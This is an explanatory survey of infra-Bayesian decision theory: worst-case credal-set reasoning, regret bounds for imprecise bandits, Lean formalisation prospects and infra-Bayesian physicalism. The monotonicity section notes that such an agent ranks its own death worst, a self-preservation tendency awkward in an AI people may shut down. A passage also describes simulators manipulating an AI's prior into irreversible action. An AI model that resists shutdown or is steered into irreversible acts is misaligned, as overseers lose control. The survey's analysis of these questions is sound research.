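Adding a little noise solves this. If the large box is full by accident one time in a thousand, the agent has some chance of proving the wrong prediction wrong, so the environment with that prediction has infinite expected reward and is no longer the worst case. The general condition is *pseudocausality*, which requires, roughly, that a prediction about what the agent would do in some situation affects the outcome only if the agent has some chance of facing that situation. The last part of *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* gives a theorem that, under this condition, relates optimal behaviour in the formal version of such a problem to optimal behaviour in the original. It also works through problems on which both of the usual decision theories fail, the one that judges actions by what they cause and the one that judges them by what they are evidence of. Appel and Kosoy say that an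 infinite Nirvana can be made to cover every problem in which outcomes depend on the policy, but that the mathematics becomes uglier.

One participant in the discussion took the trouble with the transparent box as a sign that the theory is about which actions correlate with good outcomes rather than what logically follows from the agent's program. The person who replied partly agreed, because an agent's beliefs must take a form it can learn.

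### Is the worst case too cautious?

A reader objected that in the worst case he would have a stroke in the next few seconds, but he doesn't plan around that possibility. The reply was that the agent assumes the worst case only within each hypothesis and has a prior over many hypotheses. One of them may limit the chance of a stroke, and the agent can learn that this limit holds.

A hypothesis also has no effect on the agent's choice if its worst case is the same whatever the agent does. Suppose an agent at a slot machine assigns 95% probability to the machine working normally and 5% to the hypothesis that anything might happen, including a meteor that kills everyone. Under the second hypothesis, the worst case is 0 for every action. An action worth v on a normal machine is therefore worth 0.95v + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95v overall, so the agent ranks its actions as it would if it were certain the machine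 worked normally.

This reply has limits. If a single hypothesis leaves it completely open whether the meteor will strike, the agent will prefer actions that are worth taking even if it does, and so may spend much of its time saying goodbye. The way a designer divides possibilities among hypotheses therefore affects how cautious the agent is, and also whether it can learn. If a coin has one unknown bias throughout, the agent can learn it by counting heads, but if the hypothesis lets the bias change freely at every toss, past tosses give no information about future ones and no strategy helps.

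Another critic asked why the rule should use the worst case. An agent that assumed the *best* case, with an infinite penalty for proving the predictor wrong, would also take one box in Newcomb's problem. Appel and Kosoy want the worst case because it provides a guarantee. If the true environment fits one of the agent's hypotheses, and the hypotheses are learnable, a sufficiently patient agent will get at least about as much reward as that hypothesis guarantees. Regret bounds quantify how fast this happens. Assuming the best case provides no such guarantee. This seems a strong argument for anyone who wants to prove that a system is safe, but not a reason to think that all sensible agents must reason this way.

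### What the proofs use

Two basic results about credal sets with finitely many actions and observations give an idea of what a proof assistant would have to check. The first is that a best policy always exists. The second is that if a countable list of hypotheses is learnable at all, an agent that acts optimally for a prior with positive weight on every hypothesis will learn them. The proof of the first goes roughly as follows.

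1. Count two infinite histories as close if they first differ at a late step. The space of histories is then *compact*, which means that every infinite sequence of histories has a subsequence that approaches some history in the space. The space of policies is compact for a similar reason.
2. Count two distributions as close if they give similar expected values to continuous functions of the history. This is the *weak topology*. Under a fixed environment, a small change in the policy makes only a small change in the distribution over histories.
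3. Count two sets of distributions as close if every member of each is close to some member of the other. This is the *Hausdorff distance*. A small change in the policy also makes only a small change in the set that a hypothesis assigns to it.
4. The worst expected loss therefore changes continuously with the policy, and a continuous function on a compact space has a minimum.

A formaliser would have to choose these definitions carefully. The *total variation* distance between two distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event, is a common choice but would make step 2 false. Suppose that two policies in a world without chance agree for a million steps and then press different buttons. Each policy leads to one history with certainty, and the two histories are different, so the total variation distance is 1, the largest possible. The distance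 would be the same however long the policies agreed before pressing different buttons.

Two different sets of environments can be the same hypothesis. Suppose a set contains one environment that always shows 0 and another that always shows 1. Adding a third, which shows 0 if the agent presses the left button and 1 if it presses the right, makes no difference. Whichever button the agent presses under its policy, the third environment behaves just like one of the first two. Appel and Kosoy avoid this duplication by defining a hypothesis as a function from policies to sets of distributions over histories.

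Infradistributions bring in another layer. Some proofs also allow measures with negative parts, provided that b is large enough to keep every value from falling below zero. These make it possible to use a duality from convex analysis, under which an infradistribution can also be described by the value it gives to each reward function. For the coin whose chance of heads is between 0.3 and 0.6, a reward of x on heads and y on tails has the value

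min(0.3x + 0.7y, 0.6x + 0.4y).

A Lean project might do well to start from such functions, since they give the value of every bet directly and don't involve negative measures. But it would then need the duality theorem to connect them to the published definitions.

### What Lean already has

Mathlib already contains much of what an ordinary Bayesian agent needs. A *Markov kernel* is a rule that assigns a probability distribution over outputs to each input, subject to a technical condition that allows the probabilities to be averaged. *Markov kernels in Mathlib's probability library*, by Rémy Degenne, illustrates this with the weather: the probability of a good day is 0.8 after a good day and 0.4 after a bad one. An agent's environment is a kernel whose input is the history and the latest action, and whose output is the next observation. Degenne's work on kernels takes up about 10,000 lines.

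The main theorem in that work is *disintegration*. It splits a joint distribution of two quantities into a distribution for the first and a kernel that gives the distribution of the second once the first is known. It holds whenever the second quantity takes values in a well-behaved space, and nearly all spaces used in applied mathematics are well-behaved. Mathlib uses disintegration to define conditional distributions and the posterior of a Bayesian agent. Given an environment and a policy, Marion's theorem gives the distribution over infinite histories.

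Infra-Bayesianism needs sets of these distributions. One could apply Marion's theorem to each environment and collect the results, but the proofs about closeness and worst cases would still be needed. Disintegration may be less useful than it looks, because the infra-Bayesian update restricts a measure to what happened without dividing by the probability of what happened.

Web searches found no formalisation of infra-Bayesianism, although they could have missed a small or unfinished one. The closest work they found was *Lean Formalization of the Convex Powerdomain*, a library for describing programs that make random choices and choices with no assigned probability. It represents each program's behaviour as a nonempty, closed, convex set of distributions, and it defines how to run one program after another. An infra-Bayesian environment also chains uncertain steps together, so some of the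 library might be reusable. But its sets must meet an extra condition that suits programs, and it does not cover rewards or learning.

### A guide to the cost

De Finetti's theorem is a useful comparison because it also concerns probability distributions over infinite sequences. It shows that if the order of the observations doesn't affect their probabilities, the observations behave like independent draws from one unknown distribution. For coin tosses, this means that an agent whose probabilities don't depend on the order reasons as though the coin had a single unknown bias.

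The formalisation of over 43,000 lines mentioned in the first section is Cameron Freer's and covers three textbook proofs of the theorem. According to his January 2026 announcement, *formalization of three proofs of de Finetti's theorem*, the formalisation contains 667 theorems and lemmas and took a little under three months, with heavy use of Claude and GPT models. He had to fill gaps in Mathlib, including the theory of martingales (models of a fair game) that run backwards in time, which the first proof uses.

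The total overstates the effort needed for a single proof, because it covers three. *Three Roads to de Finetti's Theorem in Lean 4* (Freer, 2026) gives the second and third only for a narrower class of real-valued sequences. All three end with the same steps, so each had to reach the same intermediate result, which helped Freer check the AI-assisted work.

Formalizing the proof that a best policy exists for credal sets would probably take much less than this, since the proof is short and mostly uses general facts about compactness and continuity. The full theory of infradistributions could easily take more. Freer also had a 2005 textbook to follow, with settled definitions and complete proofs. An infra-Bayesian project would first have to choose between the 2020 notation and its replacements, and some parts of the theory still lack working definitions. *Infra-Bayesian Logic*, for instance,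 tries several mathematical settings for a logic based on these beliefs and finds none satisfactory.

An easier start would be to limit the number of steps, so that there are only finitely many histories. Every distribution is then a finite list of numbers, and total variation and the weak topology give the same notion of closeness. The examples with Omega, the coin and the opaque boxes fit within this limit, as does the proof that updating never gives the agent a reason to abandon its plan. This would leave out the results about learning, which need infinite histories.

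## Regret bounds for learners with imprecise models

The infra-Bayesian results that matter most to Kosoy's programme are about learning, and most of these are regret bounds. A learner's regret is the total amount by which it does worse than a stated benchmark over time, and a regret bound is an upper limit on that total. Kosoy and her co-authors have proved such bounds for some simple problems in which even the true hypothesis describes only part of the world.

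### Regret for an ordinary bandit

A *bandit* is a learning problem named after the slot machine, or one-armed bandit. On each round the learner picks one of several *arms* and receives a random reward. Each arm has its own distribution of rewards, which never changes but which the learner doesn't know. If the best arm pays E* on average, the expected regret after N rounds is

N·E* − (the learner's expected total reward).

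Suppose one arm gives an average reward of 0.5 and another gives 0.3. Each pull of the worse arm adds 0.2 to the regret, but the learner has to pull it a few times to find out that it is worse.

The standard method, UCB (for "upper confidence bound"), gives each arm a score equal to its average reward so far plus a bonus that shrinks as the arm gets more pulls. It then plays the arm with the highest score. If this optimistic score is right, the learner is already playing the best arm. If it is too high, further pulls will bring it down. For k arms with rewards between −1 and 1, Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, quotes an upper bound on UCB's regret of

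8√(kN ln N) + 3k.

Every algorithm has regret of at least √(kN)/10 on some problem, so none can do much better on every problem. When the best arm beats the next best by g, UCB's regret is also at most 16k ln N/g + 3k, which grows far more slowly with N.

### When each arm has a set of distributions

In Kosoy's bandits, each arm has a credal set instead of a single distribution, and a hypothesis assigns a credal set to every arm. The learner sees an *outcome*, which may contain more information than the reward. After the learner picks an arm each round, nature may choose any distribution in that arm's set, and its choice may depend on everything that has happened so far.

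An arm's guaranteed reward is its lowest expected reward over its credal set. Let V be the highest guaranteed reward of any arm under the true hypothesis. The regret is then

N·V − (the learner's expected total reward against the worst nature the hypothesis allows).

This is a modest benchmark. Suppose the true hypothesis is that the mean reward is between 0.4 and 0.9 for arm A and between 0.5 and 0.6 for arm B. Then V is 0.5, and a learner that gets 0.5 a round from arm B has no regret, even if arm A would have given 0.9 every time.

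One reason not to require a stronger guarantee is that, in a family of sequential problems cited in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025), regret against the best action in hindsight must grow exponentially with episode length. The paper also notes that several hypotheses can be true at once. If the learner's hypotheses include the more precise one that arm A gives a reward of exactly 0.9, and this is also true, a low-regret learner must eventually earn about 0.9 per round.

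Kosoy uses traffic lights as an example. Residents of one district drive either to the beach or to the cinema, and a third road crosses both routes. The expected total number of leisure trips is fixed but unknown. The hypothesis doesn't specify how the trips divide between the two routes, which depends on the weather, the films showing and the lights themselves. In the worst case, everybody takes the route with the longer wait. The best light setting therefore makes the average wait the same on both routes, since favouring one would delay the crossing traffic without improving the worst case. Ordinary bandit algorithms don't fit this problem because the division can change from day to day. Algorithms for *adversarial* bandits allow such changes, but with infinitely many arms they need the reward to vary with the arm in some regular way. That condition can fail here because drivers may switch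 routes abruptly when a light's setting passes some threshold.

### How IUCB works

Another of Kosoy's examples has three outcomes, 0, 1 and 2, with a reward of 1 for outcome 2 and 0 for the others. The distributions over these outcomes form a triangle. Each corner makes one outcome certain, and the centre makes all three equally likely. An arm is an angle x, and the unknown hypothesis is an angle θ. When the learner plays x, nature may pick any distribution on the line through the centre at angle x + θ. If this line is parallel to the side joining outcomes 0 and 1, outcome 2 has probability 1/3 everywhere on it. Any other line lets nature choose a lower probability, so V is 1/3, and the learner has to find the arm that makes the line parallel to that side.

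Kosoy's algorithm, IUCB ("imprecise UCB"), applies UCB's optimism to whole hypotheses.

1. Keep a set of hypotheses that fit the data so far. At the start it contains all of them.
2. Find the hypothesis in the set that promises the highest guaranteed reward, and play its best arm.
3. Keep playing that arm and averaging the outcomes. For each hypothesis in the set, measure how far its parameters are from fitting the average outcome. Stop after τ rounds if the largest of these distances is at least 2(D + 1)η/√τ, where D is the number of parameters and η is an allowance for noise.
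4. Discard every hypothesis whose distance is more than η/√τ, and go back to step 2.

The average of τ outcomes is usually off by about 1/√τ, so with a suitable η the true hypothesis almost certainly stays in the set at step 4. While an arm is in use, the average outcome stays close to what the optimistic hypothesis allows, so the reward is nearly as high as that hypothesis guarantees. The guaranteed reward is at least V while the true hypothesis remains in the set. When the learner stops using the arm, the set becomes at least 2(D + 1) times narrower in the direction just tested. This can happen only about D² times, up to a logarithmic factor, before the set is too thin for the remaining errors to matter.

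Suppose nature always picks the centre of the triangle. Every hypothesis allows this, so IUCB will probably play one arm forever and never learn θ, but it earns 1/3 a round and has no regret. If nature instead pushes the probability of outcome 2 below 1/3, the average outcome moves away from the centre, and the line from the centre through the average reveals the angle.

### The upper bound

The theorem applies when each credal set contains all the distributions whose *average outcome* satisfies certain linear equations. The coefficients of these equations must depend linearly on the hypothesis's parameters, though they may depend on the arm in any continuous way. The reward must also be a convex function of the outcome that doesn't change too steeply. Under these conditions, IUCB's regret is

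Õ(R · S⁻¹ · D_Z² · D_W^(5/6) · √N + D_Z² · C),

where Õ hides constants and logarithmic factors, and

- D_Z is the number of parameters in a hypothesis (D in the steps above);
- D_W is the number of independent equations for each arm;
- C is the difference between the highest and lowest rewards;
- R is the size of the largest hypothesis, in a norm that reflects how strongly the equations respond to different outcomes;
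- S is a kind of sine, which is small when the solutions of the equations only graze the edge of the set of possible outcomes.

Multiplying an equation by a constant can change R without changing what the equation means, so one should use the scaling that makes R smallest. The number of arms doesn't appear in the bound because only arms that are best under some hypothesis matter.

A disc of radius 1 shows why S matters. Suppose the outcomes are the points of the disc and a hypothesis confines the average outcome to a horizontal line. At height 0.99, the line meets the disc in a chord that reaches 0.141 to either side. At height 0.98, the chord reaches 0.199. An error of 0.01 in the height therefore moves the ends of the chord by almost 0.06, and the guaranteed reward may depend on their position. Near the middle of the disc, the same error moves them by only 0.00005.

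The constants are large. In the triangle, D_Z is 2, D_W is 1, C is 1, R is about 1.15 and S is at least 1/3. The learner's regret there can't exceed N/3, since its reward is never negative. The bound falls below N/3 only after billions of rounds, using the explicit constants in Kosoy's version for finite sets of outcomes and the settings she suggests. The algorithm would probably find the angle much sooner, but the theorem doesn't prove this.

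### A faster rate, and limits on any algorithm

The triangle also suggests where the √N comes from. If nature moves the distribution about 1/√N away from the centre, the learner can lose about 1/√N per round. The learner needs about N rounds to distinguish a shift that small from noise, so the total loss is about √N.

If nature can't hide a mistake in this way, regret grows only with ln N. Kosoy's *gap* g concerns a wrong hypothesis that promises at least as much as the true one and recommends an arm that isn't the best. The gap is positive if, for every such arm, the average outcomes that the two hypotheses allow are at least g apart. The data will then soon expose the mistake. The triangle has no gap, because all its lines meet at the centre. A gap is certain if the *most* that any inferior arm could pay is less than the best arm guarantees. With a gap, IUCB's regret is

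Õ((R² · S⁻² · D_W^(5/3) · D_Z⁴ / g) · ln N + D_Z² · C).

This covers repeated zero-sum games with unknown payoffs, where the earlier bounds that Kosoy cites grow with √N. But for a game with three moves on each side, the coefficient is about 9^(17/3)/g, or 255,000/g, before counting the hidden factors.

Kosoy also proves that some of these parameters must appear in any bound of this kind. Ordinary linear bandits are a special case, and their known lower bound shows that regret must grow at least in proportion to D_Z·√N. In another family of examples, with the other parameters held fixed, a large enough R forces regret to grow in proportion to N, so the learner never improves. Nobody knows whether D_W must appear in the bound.

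The lower bound for S also explains why the theorem allows only equations. As S shrinks in Kosoy's example, the equations turn into inequalities, and regret must grow at least as fast as N^((d−3)/(d−1)), where d is the dimension of the space of arms. The bound is N^0.5 for d = 5 and N^0.98 for d = 101. The simplest belief in the previous section, that a coin's chance of heads is between 0.3 and 0.6, is a pair of inequalities, so IUCB's guarantee doesn't cover a learner that sees only the tosses.

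### Sequences of decisions

Appel and Kosoy's theory covers more than linear equations. It uses a number called the *decision-estimation coefficient*, which other researchers had introduced for hypotheses that give a single distribution for each action. Suppose that the learner's current estimate of the world is M̄. It picks a probability distribution p over actions, and an opponent then looks for a hypothesis M under which the learner would have high regret but which its observations could hardly tell apart from M̄. The coefficient is the regret the learner faces if it picks p as well as possible:

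min over p, max over μ, of E[V_M − f(a)], subject to E[d(M̄(a) → M(a))²] ≤ ε².

V_M is the best reward that M guarantees, and f(a) is the reward that M̄ guarantees for action a. The opponent's μ spreads a total weight of at most 1 over the hypotheses. A hypothesis at twice the permitted squared distance can therefore still have a weight of 1/2, which is why Appel and Kosoy call this version "fuzzy".

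The distance d is asymmetric. The distance from M̄ to M is the furthest that any distribution in M̄'s set lies from M's set. Suppose M̄ is the hypothesis that a coin is fair, and M is the hypothesis that its chance of heads is between 0.3 and 0.6. The distance from M̄ to M is zero because M's set includes the fair coin, so data from a fair coin will never count against M. The distance from M to M̄ is not zero, because M's set also includes biased coins.

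Appel and Kosoy's main result is that an algorithm that picks p in this way has regret that scales with the coefficient and with the errors of the method that supplies M̄. That method must fit the data without overestimating rewards. A good fit ensures this for single distributions, but not for sets. The method they use to supply M̄ imitates a prediction market, as logical induction does. They also prove a lower bound on regret. It doesn't match the upper bound, but together the two determine exactly which classes of hypotheses let a learner keep its regret over T rounds below T raised to some fixed power less than 1.

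The theory applies to sequential problems if one treats a plan for a whole episode as a single action and everything that happens in the episode as a single observation. For a problem with s states, k actions and T episodes of H steps each, where nature chooses the distribution of each state transition from a set, Appel and Kosoy obtain a regret bound of Õ(H·√(s³kT)), compared with Õ(H²·(skT²)^(1/3)) in earlier work. Ignoring the hidden factors, the new bound is smaller once T exceeds s⁷k/H⁶. With 4 actions and 10 steps, that threshold is 40 episodes for 10 states and 400 million for 100 states. For linear bandits, they reduce the dependence on the number of parameters from D_Z² to D_Z, which is the best power possible. They don't show that any of this is feasible to compute.

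### Which cases a computer can handle

*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* takes up that question. Here Kosoy and Pathak (2026) find one natural case with an efficient algorithm and show that several small changes to it make the problem intractable. ("Robust bandits" is the new name for imprecise bandits.)

In the efficient case, the arms form a ball, the outcomes form a ball, the reward is linear, and each hypothesis has the form Cy + Bx + d = 0 for an arm x and an average outcome y. Kosoy and Pathak also require S to stay above a known limit. Their learner treats an arm and an outcome as one list of numbers. The true equations confine these lists to a flat subspace, and the learner keeps an ellipsoid that covers roughly the part of the subspace it has seen. It scores each arm by the lowest value, over all outcomes, of

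reward + λ × penalty,

where the penalty is the squared distance from the ellipsoid's centre, scaled so that it equals 1 everywhere on the ellipsoid's surface. It plays the arm with the highest score and keeps track of the average outcome. When the number of rounds times the penalty of the average reaches 1, the learner stretches the ellipsoid towards that average and chooses again.

Each stretch at least doubles a determinant that can't grow very large, so there are only about log T stretches. The regret is about λ for each stretch plus 1/λ for each round. Setting λ to √T makes the total regret about √T, up to logarithmic factors, and the known lower bound for linear bandits shows that no algorithm can improve on this power of T. Choosing an arm means maximising a minimum, which a duality argument turns into a single maximisation that an existing algorithm can solve in polynomial time.

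An earlier version of the algorithm played each arm it chose for a fixed number of rounds before reconsidering, and its regret bound grew as T^(2/3). Over a million rounds, T^(2/3) is 10,000 and √T is 1,000, before the other factors in the bounds. According to the paper's disclosure, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra improved the bound to √T after Kosoy and Pathak gave it their notes. They had proved the T^(2/3) bound and the hardness results mostly by themselves. AI systems also drafted the appendix proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, over many rounds of feedback from Kosoy and Pathak.

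The problem becomes hard if the arms form a cube instead of a ball. Kosoy and Pathak show this with MAX-CUT, the problem of dividing the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible join points in different groups. An arm gives each point a number between −1 and 1. For each link, the hypothesis fixes one coordinate of the average outcome in proportion to the difference between the numbers at the link's two ends. Another coordinate is the reward, which nature may make as low as the ball allows. Larger differences leave nature less room within the ball to lower the reward, so the arm with the best guarantee maximizes the sum of squared differences. Some arm with only −1s and 1s always reaches this maximum. In the sum for such an arm, each link between the groups contributes 4 and every other link contributes 0. Finding that arm therefore means solving MAX-CUT, which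 is NP-complete.

In this example, choosing a good arm is hard even for someone who knows the true hypothesis. Running an efficient learner against a simulation of that hypothesis until it found a good arm would solve MAX-CUT efficiently, which hardly any computer scientist expects to be possible. Similar arguments rule out efficient learners, in general, when the outcomes form a simplex (the shape of the distributions over a finite set) or when the coefficients of the outcome may depend on the arm.

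Learning can also be computationally hard even when the best arm is easy to find for a known hypothesis. Suppose each hypothesis specifies a hidden group of k people, and the best arm is to name that group. Nature can show the learner the same friendship network on every round. That network is consistent with any group of k people who are all friends with one another, and the learner gets the full reward only by naming such a group. Finding one is again an NP-complete problem.

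These results concern the worst case as the problem grows. The triangle, for example, has a simplex of outcomes, but it should be easy to solve because it has only three outcomes and one unknown angle.

### The distance to an alignment guarantee

Kosoy and Pathak call their work "a small step" towards what alignment needs, and that seems fair. In all these theorems, the reward is a known function of what the learner observes, whereas an AI system meant to serve people would first have to learn what they value. The bounds also limit total regret rather than the regret in each round. Over a million rounds, a bound of √N allows a regret of 1 in each of a thousand rounds. That may be acceptable for traffic lights, but not if one of those rounds could be a catastrophe. The learner also gets a fresh start with each new round or episode, which the real world might not allow. Kosoy hopes to extend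 the theory to problems with a lasting state.

The theorems still assume that one of the learner's hypotheses is true. This assumption is much weaker than ordinary realizability because the hypothesis may leave most of the world undescribed, but if it leaves too much undescribed, the learner is guaranteed almost no reward. A practical learner therefore needs a class of hypotheses that is informative enough to be useful, simple enough to learn and feasible to compute with. The hardness results show that a reasonable-looking class can easily be infeasible to compute with.

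### Learning theory in Lean

AI agents have recently written large parts of classical learning theory in Lean. FormalSLT, the library described in *From Agents to Axioms*, contains 45 modules, 20,080 lines and 412 theorems and lemmas. It covers several measures of the complexity of a hypothesis class (VC dimension, Rademacher complexity and covering numbers) and two other ways to prove that a learner will do well on new data (PAC-Bayes bounds and algorithmic stability). It also includes Azuma's inequality, which bounds how far a sum of random errors can drift.

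*From Agents to Axioms* contributes a procedure for accepting work from AI agents without having to trust them. It claims no new theorem. Each agent worked on a stated theorem in its own copy of the library and submitted the result as a proposed change. A change could enter the library only if it compiled and passed checks for shortcuts in the proofs and for axioms beyond Lean's usual three. In a run of about 62 hours in May 2026, the agents submitted 67 changes, and 60 were accepted.

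The *Formal Learning Theory Kernel* is about the same size, with 21,522 lines, 354 theorems and no `sorry`. It is a library of theorems, not the kernel that checks Lean proofs. People guided an AI search for the proofs. Its central result is the fundamental theorem of statistical learning, which says, roughly, that a class of yes-or-no rules is learnable from random examples exactly when its VC dimension is finite. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the rules can label in every possible way. The library also covers online learning, where an adversary may choose the examples, and Gold-style learning, where the learner must eventually settle on a correct answer.

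Some classes of rules can be learned from random examples but not from examples chosen by an adversary. One such class is the rules that answer "yes" for every number above some cut-off. A learner can approximate the cut-off well from random examples, but an adversary can keep asking about a number between the highest known "no" and the lowest known "yes" and declare every answer wrong.

The project also includes a claimed correction to a 2024 paper by Krapp and Wirth. The correction concerns measurability, meaning which sets have a well-defined probability, and depends on a difference between Borel sets and analytic sets. Lean can confirm the stated difference, but a person would have to read the 2024 paper to check whether it claimed otherwise.

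Both libraries are mainly about learning to predict from examples, so a proof about imprecise bandits could reuse only parts of them. The most useful part is Azuma's inequality. Nature may change the distribution on every round, so the outcomes aren't independent, but the inequality requires only that each error is bounded and averages zero given the past. Kosoy and Pathak use it to show that the average outcome stays close to what the true hypothesis allows. The rest of the proof of their regret bound is short and mostly linear algebra: the doubling determinant, distances to a subspace, and the effect of S. The bound would be a good first target for machine-checking a theorem about imprecise beliefs.

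The claim that the algorithm is efficient would take much more work to machine-check. It relies on Sion's minimax theorem, which allows swapping a minimum and a maximum over suitable convex sets. The *Formal Learning Theory Kernel* includes an approximate minimax argument, but probably not one general enough for this. A full proof would also require formalising the existing algorithm for the final maximisation, proving it correct, and giving a formal account of running time, which the Lean proofs about debate did not include.

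## Infra-Bayesian physicalism: results whose definitions are still moving

Infra-Bayesian agents have so far been separate from their environment, like a bandit learner outside the slot machine or Alexei outside his game. Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* removes that separation and studies how an agent can hold beliefs about a physical world without giving itself a special place in it.

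### A towel over the camera

Physicists describe the world in terms of particles or fields, but AIXI's hypotheses have to predict what a camera will show. Each hypothesis therefore needs *bridge rules* as well as laws of physics, to specify where the agent is in the universe and how to turn the state of the fields there into pixels. Kosoy and Appel think the bridge rules are probably longer than the laws.

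This has odd effects on an agent that favours short hypotheses. If somebody throws a towel over its camera, the agent may take seriously the hypothesis that physics works as usual until every pixel is black, after which the constants of nature change. This hypothesis is only a few bits longer than ordinary physics because "every pixel is black" is a short phrase in the language of pixels, though it would be a very contrived law in the language of physics.

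Somebody could also exploit the length of the bridge rules. Beings in another universe could simulate our AI and store its observations somewhere very easy to describe. If this makes the bridge rules 100 bits shorter, the AI's prior favours the simulation by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰. The simulators then control what the AI expects, and can persuade it to do something irreversible before its observations contradict the simulation. In the interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy admitted to Daniel Filan that this sounds absurd, but that she finds it more convincing the more she thinks about it.

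For pure prediction, a few thousand extra bits hardly matter, because of the bound on log loss in the first section. But an agent that must guess an n-bit password to get its reward needs around 2ⁿ attempts.

### Which programs are running?

A physicalist hypothesis is a joint belief Θ about the physical state and the computational universe, in the form of a set of probability distributions. The possible physical states can differ between hypotheses, so one hypothesis can be about tennis balls and another about quantum fields. A *computational universe* is a complete list of what every program outputs. The list can include an output for a program that never halts, because the agent will never see evidence about that output. The agent minimises loss, so its worst case is the highest expected loss over the distributions in Θ.

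The *bridge transform* takes Θ and works out which programs the physical world is running. Roughly, a program is running if the world would look different had its output been different. To make this exact, Kosoy and Appel consider triples (y, α, x), where x is a physical state, y is a list of outputs, and α is a set of lists that includes y. The set α contains every list that the physical world doesn't rule out. An assignment of weights to these triples belongs to the transformed belief if it passes the following test for every rule s that turns lists of outputs into other lists:

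1. Replace y with s(y) in each triple.
2. Delete the weight of any triple whose new list is not in α.
3. Ignore α. The weights that remain on pairs of lists and states must be allowed by Θ.

Suppose there is one program, which prints 0 or 1, and the agent has no idea which. A lamp depends on the output like this:

| | Lamp on | Lamp off |
|---|---|---|
| Program prints 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Program prints 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
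| Smaller of the two | 0.3 | 0.1 |

If the program isn't running, α contains both outputs, so step 2 deletes nothing and the weight must be acceptable whichever output it is moved to. The weight can be at most 0.3 with the lamp on and 0.1 with the lamp off, or 0.4 in total. The program is therefore running with probability at least 0.6, which is the total variation distance between the two rows. For example, the lamp could ignore the program 40% of the time and show its output otherwise. *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* proves that this distance gives the answer for any one program with two outputs.

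With two programs, "running" becomes less clear-cut. Suppose the lamp is on exactly when their outputs differ. If it is on, α can be {01, 10}. The state of the world then determines that the outputs differ, but not what either program prints.

Ordinary probabilities would not work here. If the agent believed that each output had probability exactly 1/2, moving any weight from 0 to 1 would give 1 more than its fixed share, so the test would fail and every program would count as running. The question makes sense only if the agent is uncertain about the output in the infra-Bayesian sense, with no settled probability.

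### How the agent finds itself

The agent knows its own source code, a program that takes a history of observations and returns an action. It needs no bridge rule to check whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room. It supposes first that on seeing one it would raise its left hand, and then that it would raise its right. If the physical world differs between the two cases, the world is running the agent's program on the input "red room".

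In infra-Bayesian physicalism, it matters whether a program runs on a given input, but not how many copies of it run. To explain why, Kosoy asked Filan to consider two servers running the same AI in separate rooms, then side by side, then a single machine that computes every byte twice in case of errors. She sees no principled point at which the two copies become one.

To choose an action, an agent compares what would follow from different policies. Kosoy and Appel's definition for this, which they call tentative, holds the agent responsible for what its program does on a history only when the world has also run the program on every earlier stage of that history, and when the agent's computer has returned correct results. A simpler rule would hold the agent responsible for whatever its program does on any input. But someone might run the program with fake memories, and an agent that had to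 allow for this could never trust its memory enough to learn. One result in the definition's favour is that what the policy would do after actions it would never have taken makes no difference.

Infra-Bayesian physicalism agrees with the older theory where a boundary between agent and world really exists. In ordinary cause-and-effect environments that don't simulate the agent in histories that never happen, a policy's physicalist loss equals its original loss. This equality fails for some of the predictor problems that infra-Bayesianism was meant to handle, because if the predictor simulates a selfish agent in a situation that never happens, the agent counts the simulation as one of its own experiences.

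### The monotonicity problem

The test on the lamp limits the probability that the program is *not* running to at most 0.4. It sets no upper limit on the probability that the program is running, because the program could be running in some detail the hypothesis leaves out. Kosoy and Appel want this asymmetry because a finer description of the same world, in atoms instead of tennis balls, should only narrow the agent's beliefs, and the finer detail may involve more programs.

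Suppose the agent loses 1 if the program doesn't run. Its worst expected loss is 0.4, and it could reduce this by making the lamp follow the program more closely. If it loses 1 when the program *does* run, its worst expected loss is 1 whatever it does to the lamp, so a wish for a program not to run can't affect its choices. The theory therefore requires that running more programs never increases the loss, a requirement called the *monotonicity principle*.

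For a selfish agent that cares only about being in a red room or a green room, being in neither must be the worst outcome and being in both the best. It may prefer red to green, but it can't prefer not existing to either. Death is therefore its worst outcome, and more copies of itself can never make an outcome worse by its own preferences. This is an awkward property in an AI that people may want to shut down. For an unselfish agent, the worst outcome is the destruction of everything it cares about. Yet most people can imagine a world so full of suffering that it would be better if that world didn't exist.

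Kosoy and Appel gave four possible replies, roughly in order of plausibility:

- Perfect physicalists do obey the principle, but people aren't perfect physicalists, and evolution had no reason to make them so. A theory of human values would then need something extra, such as a rule for which of several copies a person expects to be.
- The formalism is wrong. A cheap repair keeps only the cases with the fewest programs running, so that the lamp's program would run with probability exactly 0.6. But this spoils the way beliefs narrow as descriptions become finer, which they expect would damage learning.
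- Nobody can be certain that death is the end. A preference for death over some terrible life could be a prior that leans towards an afterlife.
- The principle is right, and people should accept its consequences.

The afterlife reply is hard to believe, because people who would rather a torture chamber didn't exist aren't predicting what happens to the victims next. Kosoy wrote a year later that every solution she knew still meant "biting a strange philosophical bullet".

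The practical damage might be limited. An AI that adopted a user's values in monotonic form would choose wrongly between destroying everything and something even worse, but it would face that choice only if something had already gone badly wrong. It might also create several disconnected worlds, some good and some bad, and count only the good ones. Kosoy and Appel see little reason for it to do this, except perhaps when it serves several people. For example, it might make Alice a world she loves in which terrible things happen to Bob.

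*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, published by Marcus Ogren in April 2025, gives new definitions that remove the monotonicity requirement. The change was designed for certain preferences, but it also affects an argument about quantum mechanics that Kosoy had described to Filan. In this physicalist account, every measurable quantity has a value. The account uses the usual quantum rule for the probabilities of each quantity separately and leaves the correlations between them unspecified. Monotonicity makes the worst case the one in which the universe runs as few programs as possible, and Kosoy believes that this case reproduces the standard predictions. When she spoke to Filan, she had worked out only some simple cases in enough detail to be sure of them. Anyone who adopts a definition without monotonicity has to check whether the argument still works.

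### Physicalist Superimitation

The theory's most ambitious use is a proposal for aligning an AI. Kosoy first called it PreDCA, for "precursor detection, classification and assistance", then renamed it Physicalist Superimitation. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes it as a "hypothesized" protocol for an AI that reliably learns its user's values and acts on them. In her original outline, the AI does the following for each hypothesis about the universe.

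1. It uses the bridge transform to find out which programs are running.
2. It works out which of those programs are agents, and what each of them wants.
3. It looks for its own *precursors*. An agent is a precursor if it could have behaved in some way that would have left the AI's program not running.
4. If any precursor is clearly not a human, an animal or an earlier AI, it discards the hypothesis.
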